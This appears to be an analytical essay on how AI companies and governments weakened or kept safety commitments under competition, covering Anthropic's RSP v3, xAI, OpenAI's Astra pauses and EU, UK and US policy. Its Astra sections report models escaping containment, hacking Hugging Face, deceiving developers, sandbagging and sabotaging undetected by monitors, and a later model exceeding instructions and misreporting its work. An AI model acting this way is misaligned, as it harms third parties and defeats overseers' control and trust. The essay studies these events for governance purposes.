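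Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the original idea and led the drafting of version 3.0, instead emphasized flaws in the policy's design. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) wrote that he had pushed for the change since February 2025, mainly to correct these flaws. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way for the company to become secure against state attackers that quickly without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down almost as much.

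He also expected a pause by Anthropic alone to backfire. While the evidence remained ambiguous, the company would look alarmist, and rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. Some companies not far behind the leaders would treat the pause as an opportunity.

Competition is therefore a credible part of the explanation. Anthropic had written a clause about competition into the policy in 2024, well before it needed to justify a change. But Anthropic didn't claim that any particular rival had crossed a threshold without protection, which is what the old clause required. Karnofsky preferred a new policy to using that clause because he feared that if Anthropic used it and nobody was alarmed, other developers would learn that they could drop such commitments whenever the commitments became inconvenient.

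### The temptation not to declare a threshold reached

Karnofsky also described feeling "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows where it comes from. Suppose a company would lose $1 billion if it released a dangerous model without the required safeguards. Let p be the probability, in the company's own estimate, that the model has crossed the threshold, and K the cost of the safeguards. If the safeguards would prevent the loss, a company that cares only about profit declares the threshold reached when

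p × $1 billion > K

If the safeguards are filters costing $50 million, the company declares the model dangerous once it sees more than a 5 percent chance that it is. If the only safeguard is a pause costing $800 million, the company waits until it is more than 80 percent sure. Competition makes a pause more expensive, so the company will demand more proof before declaring the model dangerous.

Anthropic's behaviour is consistent with this. In May 2025 it adopted filters and tighter security when it merely could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed them. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it dropped the pause promise, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would have liked. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic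 would have had to argue formally that it had dealt with the danger of the model pursuing its own goals. It published a report on that danger anyway, so its decision did not hide the issue.

A company can also avoid burdensome safeguards by changing what a threshold requires. In the month it launched Claude Opus 4, Anthropic changed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against model theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that attackers were more likely to use a jailbreak than a stolen model. That may well be right, but the company was setting a standard that it would soon have to meet.

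Version 3.0 reduces this temptation but also requires less of Anthropic, which can now publish a finding that its models are dangerous without having to stop. If the company's case for continuing rests heavily on rivals' models being dangerous too, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board, must approve the report.

### Critics and a mixed verdict

Many critics objected that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was firm. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, one person recalled Anthropic employees insisting more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another said the change broke a promise on which people had based career decisions. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples of this. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression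 that it had committed to pausing alone, but pointed to the exceptions and the company's right to revise the policy.

Others had never believed the promise. Gallagher notes that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would easily discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". A commenter quoted in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* had also doubted that the policy strictly required a pause or that Anthropic would carry one out. If these critics were right, version 3.0 removed less protection than it appeared to.

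Another criticism was that Anthropic treated politics as something it couldn't change. One commenter argued that if incentives were forcing the company to abandon useful safeguards, it should say so as loudly as possible and campaign for a pause that binds everyone. Karnofsky agreed that "we can't leave this up to the companies" and thought the new reports and recommendations would help make the case for regulation.

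Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, at first disliked the new version but later viewed it more favorably. They worried that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because it could now admit the risk in a report without the scandal that breaking a public promise would have caused. They also feared that other developers would drop similar promises without adopting the reports and roadmap.

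But they had already thought a real pause was unlikely, and they preferred honesty to a commitment Anthropic wouldn't honor. Leaving the promise in place and relying on the competitor clause would have tempted the company to understate how much risk its own models added. They wanted Anthropic to push harder for regulation and to make more promises that don't depend on what rivals do, such as minimum spending on its safety goals.

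Their judgement seems fair for current safeguards, which Anthropic kept, but less convincing for future ones. Missing a roadmap goal can embarrass a company, but embarrassment does it much less harm than months of lost sales.

### Thresholds at xAI and OpenAI

xAI had a much simpler rule than Anthropic's. Under the risk framework it published in August 2025, it would not release a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. Gallagher, writing for a group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, compared the rule with what xAI did next:

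| Model | Share of dishonest answers | xAI's limit | Released? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | 50% | Yes, a week after xAI published the rule |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 49% | 50% | Yes |

xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to the first model because it was for coding. Gallagher thinks loss of control is arguably a greater danger in a model that acts on a user's behalf, so the exemption is hard to defend. The second model complied, but one score just under the limit can't show whether xAI had made its models more honest or had worked only until it passed. This was non-observance of a clear numerical rule, and xAI abandoned it at the first test. Competition may have contributed, but Gallagher's account contains no direct evidence of xAI's motive.

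Vague rules give a company more room to interpret its own commitments. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for hacking. Critics argued that under OpenAI's safety framework, this rating required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI replied that the framework was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act alone for long periods. It admitted that it had no robust way to measure that ability. No outside body could settle the dispute before the launch.

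### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute found that four leading developers had weakened or voided their pause pledges, the broadest evidence that the retreat went beyond one company. The seven reviewers for its July 2026 index, who graded nine companies on 37 indicators, thought the changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board" and urged Anthropic to restore its promise. No company scored above C- for its efforts to prevent AI from threatening humanity's survival, and the highest overall grade was Anthropic's C+.

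The grades are less informative than the changed documents. Reviewers chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute published only the average of their grades. Mistral came last and, according to Axios, argued that the index penalises open models, whose business users can add their own safety controls.

The index also groups promises that differed from the start. Anthropic withdrew a general commitment to stop, while Google DeepMind had warned in early 2025 that its safeguards might depend on other developers. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the index excludes what the companies did that autumn, including OpenAI's slowdown over its Astra model.

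### OpenAI's proposal for joint limits

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that the leading developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards worked before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safeguards improved. Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

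A competitor clause lets a developer justify its own carelessness by pointing to a rival's. Under a joint limit, developers would lose less by holding back, because none could use a rival's pause to get ahead. This addresses the objection Anthropic raised in February.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested perplexity as a yardstick eight days earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and a lower score is better. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI measures it on private code that it keeps out of training, before the later stages that refine the model. The company reports the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity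 fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. A perplexity of 2.1 means the model is roughly as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among 2.1 equally likely options.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December with the company's own figures and two main objections. He said that developers' scores are not comparable because each developer tests on its own code, and that a developer could look less advanced simply by using code that is harder to predict.

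He also argued that a limit on this score would push developers towards reinforcement learning, the later stage of training, which rewards successful answers, and that this "may be a more dangerous path". Anthropic measured almost the same loss, about 0.904, for OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. Yet o1 scores 142.5 on Anthropic's index of ability, compared with 127 for GPT-4o, because o1 gained its advantage after the stage that perplexity measures.

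Neither Pachocki's essay nor Altman and Brockman's included outside checks. Kaplan's reply raised the possibility of placing independent evaluators inside the companies. Without such evaluators, a joint limit would recreate the problem Karnofsky described, because each developer would decide for itself whether it had reached a line that would be very expensive to cross.

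## OpenAI's slowdown over its Astra model in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI slowed work on its most capable model without any agreement from its rivals to do the same. Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* that this might be the first time a leading developer had held back because of what its own AI could do. The case is evidence against the prediction that safeguards that delay a release weaken first, but how strong that evidence is depends on how long the delay lasted and why OpenAI accepted it.

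### From Hugging Face to the release of Astra

During internal hacking tests in July, OpenAI's models escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI responded by halting reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer.

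A separate discovery added to the delay. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, an upcoming model not involved in the break-in. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

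According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored 100 percent on a further test of turning known flaws into working attacks, and it found two previously unknown flaws in another test.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed that its models were involved |
| 7 August | OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical |
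| 18 August | OpenAI announced the two-week halt and the hold on its largest run |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarted the large run |
| 1 September | OpenAI classified Astra as Critical |
| 3 September | OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra |
| 25 September | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again |
| 28 September | News broke that OpenAI had cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra |
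| 24 October | Reuters reported that training had resumed |

### What the new safeguards cost

OpenAI said its new security rules caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". After the break-in, the company stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Engineers had to check each kind of work before it could resume. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to more secure systems first, and as of 18 August many Astra training and testing jobs had yet to move.

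OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which had not previously covered every training run and test in which models used tools. Automated detectors now check a model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more powerful systems, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to stop the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

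OpenAI estimated that this monitoring would require an additional 20 percent or so of the computing power used to run the monitored models. This figure can't be compared with the share of computing power the company promised its Superalignment team in 2023, because it isn't a percentage of all OpenAI's computing power. The percentage may fall, as it did for Anthropic's misuse filters.

The precautions also affected customers. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to hacking, and it initially gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company monitors the released model whenever it uses tools, at "significant compute cost".

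### The evidence for going ahead

In August, OpenAI said it would gather more evidence that its models behaved as intended before starting the largest run. It restarted the run on 28 August, after putting its new safety and security requirements in place. The results it published four days later looked encouraging:

- **Jailbreaks:** Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.
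- **Cheating:** OpenAI gave both models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of tests. Astra never tried.

These results support releasing Astra more than they support restarting the large run, which was meant to produce future versions of Astra that might behave differently. OpenAI also wrote the requirements and judged whether it had met them.

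In simulations, the UK AI Security Institute found that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026). For example, it created fake identities to deceive software developers. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real. The institute published these findings more than three weeks after the model's release.

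Astra also weakened monitoring, one of the safeguards that OpenAI had just invested in. When researchers told the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI released it anyway, pointing out that Astra broke security rules less often than its predecessor when nobody told it to misbehave.

### A second pause and a cancelled launch

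On 20 September, another OpenAI research model reached the internet from a restricted training environment. The new monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

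Five days later, OpenAI announced its second pause, which covered training, testing and any use of tools by its most capable models. The company said it would resume after checking its repairs and running more simulated attacks, but would not continue training the model involved. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that OpenAI expected to "hit pause" again as other problems emerged. The pause lasted about four weeks, judging by the date of Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

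OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to use in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, for a different reason. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy than its predecessor but fell short on staying within its instructions and telling users accurately what it had done. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, adds that the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI planned to build safer versions from the same underlying model.

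After its flattering update of April 2025, OpenAI promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, and it kept that promise by cancelling GPT-6.1. The cancellation also served customers, who would not want a coding assistant that exceeds its instructions and then misreports its work. The training pauses are therefore stronger evidence that OpenAI would accept a delay mainly to protect outsiders.

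### How much did Astra slip?

Sceptics can point out that OpenAI released Astra only 27 days after saying it might be Critical. Altman wrote on the day of that announcement that the company needed "a little longer", but "hopefully not too long" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns*, 2026). OpenAI had not announced a launch date, so outsiders can't tell how long it delayed the release. Outside red teams had worked on GPT-5.6 for 36 days before its general release, so some of Astra's 27 days might have gone to testing anyway.

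OpenAI launched two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, within about three weeks of Astra. In *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, Gangwar (2026) wrote that the company was releasing models "at breakneck speed".

OpenAI used some of the delay to add protections that it arguably should have had already. John Strand, who owns a security company, said in *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* (Muncaster, 2026) that AI companies had warned others about the need for safeguards more than a year earlier but had not installed them themselves.

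The sceptical reading fits Astra's release better than it fits the training pauses. Between late July and late October, OpenAI halted important training for about six weeks in total. If the hold on the largest run began when OpenAI traced the break-in to its own models on 20 July, that run was delayed by up to 39 days. The delay could push back later models even if it hardly affected Astra.

### Why OpenAI accepted the delay

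OpenAI had more to lose from this danger than from most catastrophic risks. Its models had damaged the company's research systems and gained administrator access to one of its computing clusters. OpenAI bore that part of the harm itself, so its liability share under the earlier rule for keeping or dropping a safeguard was 100 percent. Weak security could also cause longer delays later, because OpenAI uses the same systems to develop its next models.

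But earlier damage to its own systems had not made OpenAI pause. On 4 July its models caused an outage in an internal service. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed its hacking tests, though the people responsible did not yet understand how serious the problem was. Self-interest also can't explain why OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more hacking requests, since customers who misuse the model would mostly attack other people.

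Publicity helps explain the timing. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible, so OpenAI could not have kept the incident quiet. By contrast, an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on an Australian health-statistics site in June, and the company didn't tell the authorities until September. OpenAI may not have recognised that incident at the time, so the comparison is imperfect. Publicity explains less about Astra and GPT-6.1, because outsiders would not have known either model's test results if OpenAI hadn't disclosed them. Even so, OpenAI was under such close scrutiny by then that a second public failure would have embarrassed it much more than the first.

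According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had also committed in advance to pause development once a model reached the Critical threshold, until it had worked out further safeguards. A company trying to avoid that duty could have waited for proof that Astra was Critical, but OpenAI acted when it could not rule this out. This suggests that it resisted the temptation to delay declaring a threshold reached. Acting early may have been easier because OpenAI expected the new safeguards to take weeks, whereas Anthropic had feared that its next threshold might require a pause of years.

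California's SB 53 gave this commitment some legal force. Pressure from Washington was mixed. An article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026) on 10 August reported growing efforts in Congress to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, and the Hugging Face incident prompted a Senate investigation. But the federal review of new models was voluntary, and Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI also faced legal risk for supporting restraint, because Altman's endorsement of Amodei's call for a slowdown helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

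A secure lead is the least convincing explanation for the slowdown. Anthropic's Fable had been on sale since June, and users threatened to switch to Anthropic when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1. Reece (2026) noted in *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations* that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was already attracting customers with its price and quality. But OpenAI could still sell its existing models during each delay, so it risked losing some customers but not all its revenue. GPT-6 Astra had been available for 25 days when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1.

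OpenAI's employees may have influenced the slowdown as much as its customers did. Several people who worked on safety or ethics had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, who had defended the company's shorter tests in 2025. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more researchers would have left without a pause.

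OpenAI probably slowed down because the break-in made a predicted danger visible and the company already had a written rule about how to respond. Without the break-in, OpenAI might have found it easier to reinterpret the framework, as it had done with GPT-5.3-Codex in February. Nick Mo, another security executive quoted by Muncaster, argued that open models already had similar hacking abilities. OpenAI's competitor clause might have let it use a version of that argument to relax its safeguards, but it tightened them instead. In August, however, OpenAI was already rewriting most of the framework, so the rule that applied to Astra may not apply to its successors.

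### What rivals did with the gap

Anthropic, which had at first seemed likely to take advantage of OpenAI's slowdown, disclosed around the end of August that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents involving its own agents. On 14 August, four days before OpenAI announced its halt, Anthropic had said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the company had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April, and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters.

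The two companies' pauses probably overlapped, which would have reduced the advantage either gained over the other. But Anthropic's pause wasn't public when OpenAI announced its own, so a public promise of matching restraint can't explain OpenAI's decision. Both companies had suffered similar accidents at about the same time and were preparing to sell shares to the public. Nolan thought they were now competing to look attentive to safety without slowing down so much that customers left.

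When Anthropic disclosed its pause, OpenAI was the only other leading developer to have announced one. Jackson warned that Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, which were trying to catch up, had strong incentives to continue. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to help create a way to slow frontier AI development if necessary. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of each company deciding for itself after an accident.

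## Government safety institutes and AI laws

A law can stop developers from weakening safeguards to outcompete one another, because it binds all of them. But governments also compete, for investment, jobs and technical leadership, and one that fears falling behind may relax its rules.

### When a government gains by weakening a rule

The earlier rule for keeping or dropping a safeguard has a rough equivalent for governments. A government that cares only about its own residents and firms keeps a safety rule if

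s·B ≥ C + M

- B is the rule's benefit to everyone in the world.
- s is the share of that benefit that goes to the country's own residents.
- C is the cost to domestic firms.
- M is the investment lost to countries with looser rules.

In a hypothetical example, a testing rule prevents $10 billion of expected harm worldwide, including $500 million (5 percent) in the country that passes it. If the government counts only that domestic benefit and the rule costs domestic developers $300 million, the government keeps the rule until looser rules abroad threaten to draw away more than $200 million of investment.

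Politicians will often give the $500 million less than its full weight. The people a rule would save from a disaster don't know it would save them, so they don't lobby for it, while a developer knows what the rule would cost. Governments will therefore probably first weaken rules that burden domestic firms and spread their benefits thinly. Rules that mainly burden foreign firms will probably last longer.

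A large market can also make strict rules spread, which scholars call the Brussels effect. A developer that must meet European rules to sell in Europe may apply them everywhere if that costs less than maintaining two versions of its product. This should work best for work a developer does once per model, such as training and pre-release tests. Filters, however, are easy to vary by country. X, for example, promised to block some of Grok's images only where they were illegal.

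### The American executive order

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to share safety-test results with the government. Trump revoked it within hours of taking office in January 2025. Three days later he signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He told agencies to review everything they had done under the old order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. Until they finished, they were to grant every exemption the existing rules allowed.

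In *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), the White House argued that Biden's requirements would stifle innovation and "threaten American technological leadership". Officials rarely cite competition more directly as a reason to weaken a safeguard. But neither document names China or any other rival, and the White House also cited a campaign promise and a wish to free AI from "ideological bias". Kraus explains that some Republicans regard "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy, which would have given Trump a reason to revoke the order even if no other country were developing AI.

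### Two institutes with new names

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, hacking, fraud and child sexual abuse. It gained a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although the government had pledged in 2023 that the institute would study bias and misinformation.

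Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, insisted that the institute's work "won't change", but he also presented the new name as a way to help the economy grow. He announced a partnership with Anthropic the same day.

The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute had never had the power to impose standards. CAISI kept the institute's voluntary agreements with developers and its tests for hacking, biological and chemical dangers. Its new tasks included looking for hidden weaknesses in adversaries' models and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

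Observers disagreed about how much the US AI Safety Institute changed when it was renamed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw its core mission continuing. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness.

Later events mostly support MacKenzie's view on testing. CAISI went on to test DeepSeek's models and several versions of Claude, and the British institute found jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 and unauthorised attacks by Astra. Research on bias was the clearest loss, and competition for investment explains it poorly. A few government researchers studying bias cost developers almost nothing, so no company would move to a country because it had stopped that research. Kraus suggests that foreign leaders who wanted to calm relations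 with Trump had reason to avoid policies he disliked. That explanation fits the British decision better.

Carvao's worry about accountability looks more justified now. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the American institute, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been told to report informally to a White House office. Closer political control can make it harder for an institute to report unwelcome results, even if it runs the same tests.

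### Europe's abandoned liability rules

The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in September 2022. It would have helped people sue over harm from AI in two ways, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. Courts could have presumed that an AI system caused the harm unless the company showed otherwise, and could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Both changes would have made companies liable for a larger share of the harm from AI.

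On 11 February 2025 the European Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive. Its official reason was "No foreseeable agreement" (quoted in IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, argued that the directive would have led to different rules in different member states (IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025)). The withdrawal became official in October.

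Competitiveness was also part of the background. Mondaq's *EU Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive* links the withdrawal to a wider programme of deregulation, and notes that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had promised at the Paris summit to "cut red tape".

American pressure probably does not explain the Commission's decision. Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation at the same summit, but the Commission published its plan on the summit's last day and is unlikely to have rewritten a year's work programme overnight. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) points out that the proposal's prospects were already poor. France had questioned it before Trump's election, and in May 2025 a committee of the European Parliament called it premature and unnecessary.

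Verfassungsblog predicted that the withdrawal of the EU's AI Liability Directive would affect victims more than businesses. The directive would have changed how people prove a claim but would not have created a single European liability law, so companies would still have needed lawyers in each country. Victims can still use the revised Product Liability Directive, which now covers software. But it doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as those a person suffers when a faulty system wrongly refuses them a loan.

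The directive had never taken effect, so Europeans lost a planned safeguard and not an existing one.

### A law that postponed some duties and added a ban

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
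| Stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The lawmakers gave practical reasons: technical standards were late, some countries had not set up the authorities that would enforce the duties, and going ahead would have raised companies' costs. Elsewhere in the text, they cited competitiveness as a reason to make overlapping rules easier to follow, but they did not argue that Europe had to match looser rules in America or China. A government that wanted to weaken the duties could have let the standards run late, but there are simpler explanations for why they were late.

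The postponement also removes some protection permanently. A company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the duties apply can keep selling it afterwards without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This gives developers a reason to launch just before the deadline. A hiring tool launched in November 2027, for example, could escape duties that would have applied under the old timetable.

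The Omnibus weakened other duties. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, but don't have to guarantee any particular level of it.

The same law banned "nudification" systems, which create realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban covers specialised apps, and it also applies to a general image tool if users can predictably and repeatedly make such images with it and the provider has no reasonable safeguards, as critics alleged of Grok. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

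One day after enforcement of the EU's ban on AI nudification began, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still available in the EU (NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026)).

The Omnibus is a useful comparison because the same lawmakers weakened the duties on high-risk AI systems and added a protection against nudification apps. Both measures protect third parties, but the harm from nudification apps is easier to see. A woman whose photograph has been altered can show it to a journalist, while a job applicant may never learn that a faulty system rejected her. The high-risk duties also burden banks, employers and manufacturers across Europe, whereas nudification apps have few respectable defenders.

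Lawmakers also kept the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, though France had once opposed them on Mistral's behalf. The code of practice that explains how to meet these duties has limited legal force, and following it does not prove compliance. Most leading developers of these models are American, so the theory predicts that lawmakers would keep these duties while postponing those that burden many European firms. But their decision also fits the official explanation, because the code was ready and the standards for high-risk systems were not.

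### California, New York and OpenAI's request

In September 2025, California's governor signed SB 53, a law regulating frontier AI and the first of its kind in the United States. California was an unlikely state to act early, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. But the law mostly requires the kinds of frameworks and reports that the leading companies were already publishing, so complying cost them little. Leaving the state would also be expensive for a developer, because most of its researchers live there.

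New York followed that December with the RAISE Act, a similar law that gives companies 72 hours to report serious incidents, compared with 15 days in California. Both states moved towards stricter rules even though they want to attract AI companies.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) explains that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face without triggering any of the law's disclosure duties. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or testing. It also wanted mandatory monitoring for serious incidents and stronger security throughout development.

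This request fits the prediction that companies accept costly restraints more readily when their rivals must accept them too. OpenAI was already paying for the monitoring, so the amendment would have cost its competitors more. The company also proposed limiting the definition of a serious incident to conduct that could get past an outside organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That definition would probably have excluded the outage that OpenAI's models caused inside the company in July.

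### The federal proposals and Anthropic's draft

In 2025, Congress considered banning most state AI laws without replacing them. In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would have created national rules and overridden state laws on frontier AI. Obernolte said it would protect Americans from catastrophe and keep the United States "the global leader in AI", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Politicians can therefore use international competition to argue for regulation as well as against it.

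By December there were three serious proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None would override stronger state laws. Anthropic's draft, which Politico published in October, would have.

| Proposal | Who tests models | How the government could block one |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The commerce secretary could block its release |
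| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | No release without approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | A new regulator could block it, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who certify themselves | The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities, and would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem, given how quickly AI is advancing.

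Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill could make a dangerous model harder to block than under existing law. A court would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public, but the draft does not tell it to consider the harm from allowing the release. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point", much as New York's garages competed to pass polluting cars.

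The draft also contained provisions on security, escaped models and automated AI research that Hashim thought better than those in the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic promised to revise the wording on state laws. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company earlier that year, so it had good reason to fear giving officials a new power they might use against it. Its motive probably had little to do with foreign rivals.

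The Trump administration preferred voluntary measures. At a White House event in September, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that the companies in the resulting nonbinding accord agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, also reports January dates for standards on controlling AI and for reviews by company boards. Bullock's objection applies here too if the companies can choose their own auditors.

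### Who pays, who is protected, and who notices

| Measure | What happened | Who mainly pays | Who is protected | Is the harm easy to see? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's reporting duties | Revoked | A few American developers | The public | Not before a disaster |
| British research on bias | Dropped | Taxpayers | People whom AI treats unfairly | Rarely |
| EU liability directive | Withdrawn | Companies that make or use AI | People whom AI harms | Sometimes |
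| EU high-risk duties | Postponed | Many businesses across Europe | Job applicants, borrowers, suspects | Rarely |
| EU general-purpose duties | Kept | A few mostly foreign developers | The public | Not before a disaster |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Added | A few large developers | The public | Not before a disaster |
| EU nudification ban | Added | Makers of image tools | People in the images | Yes |

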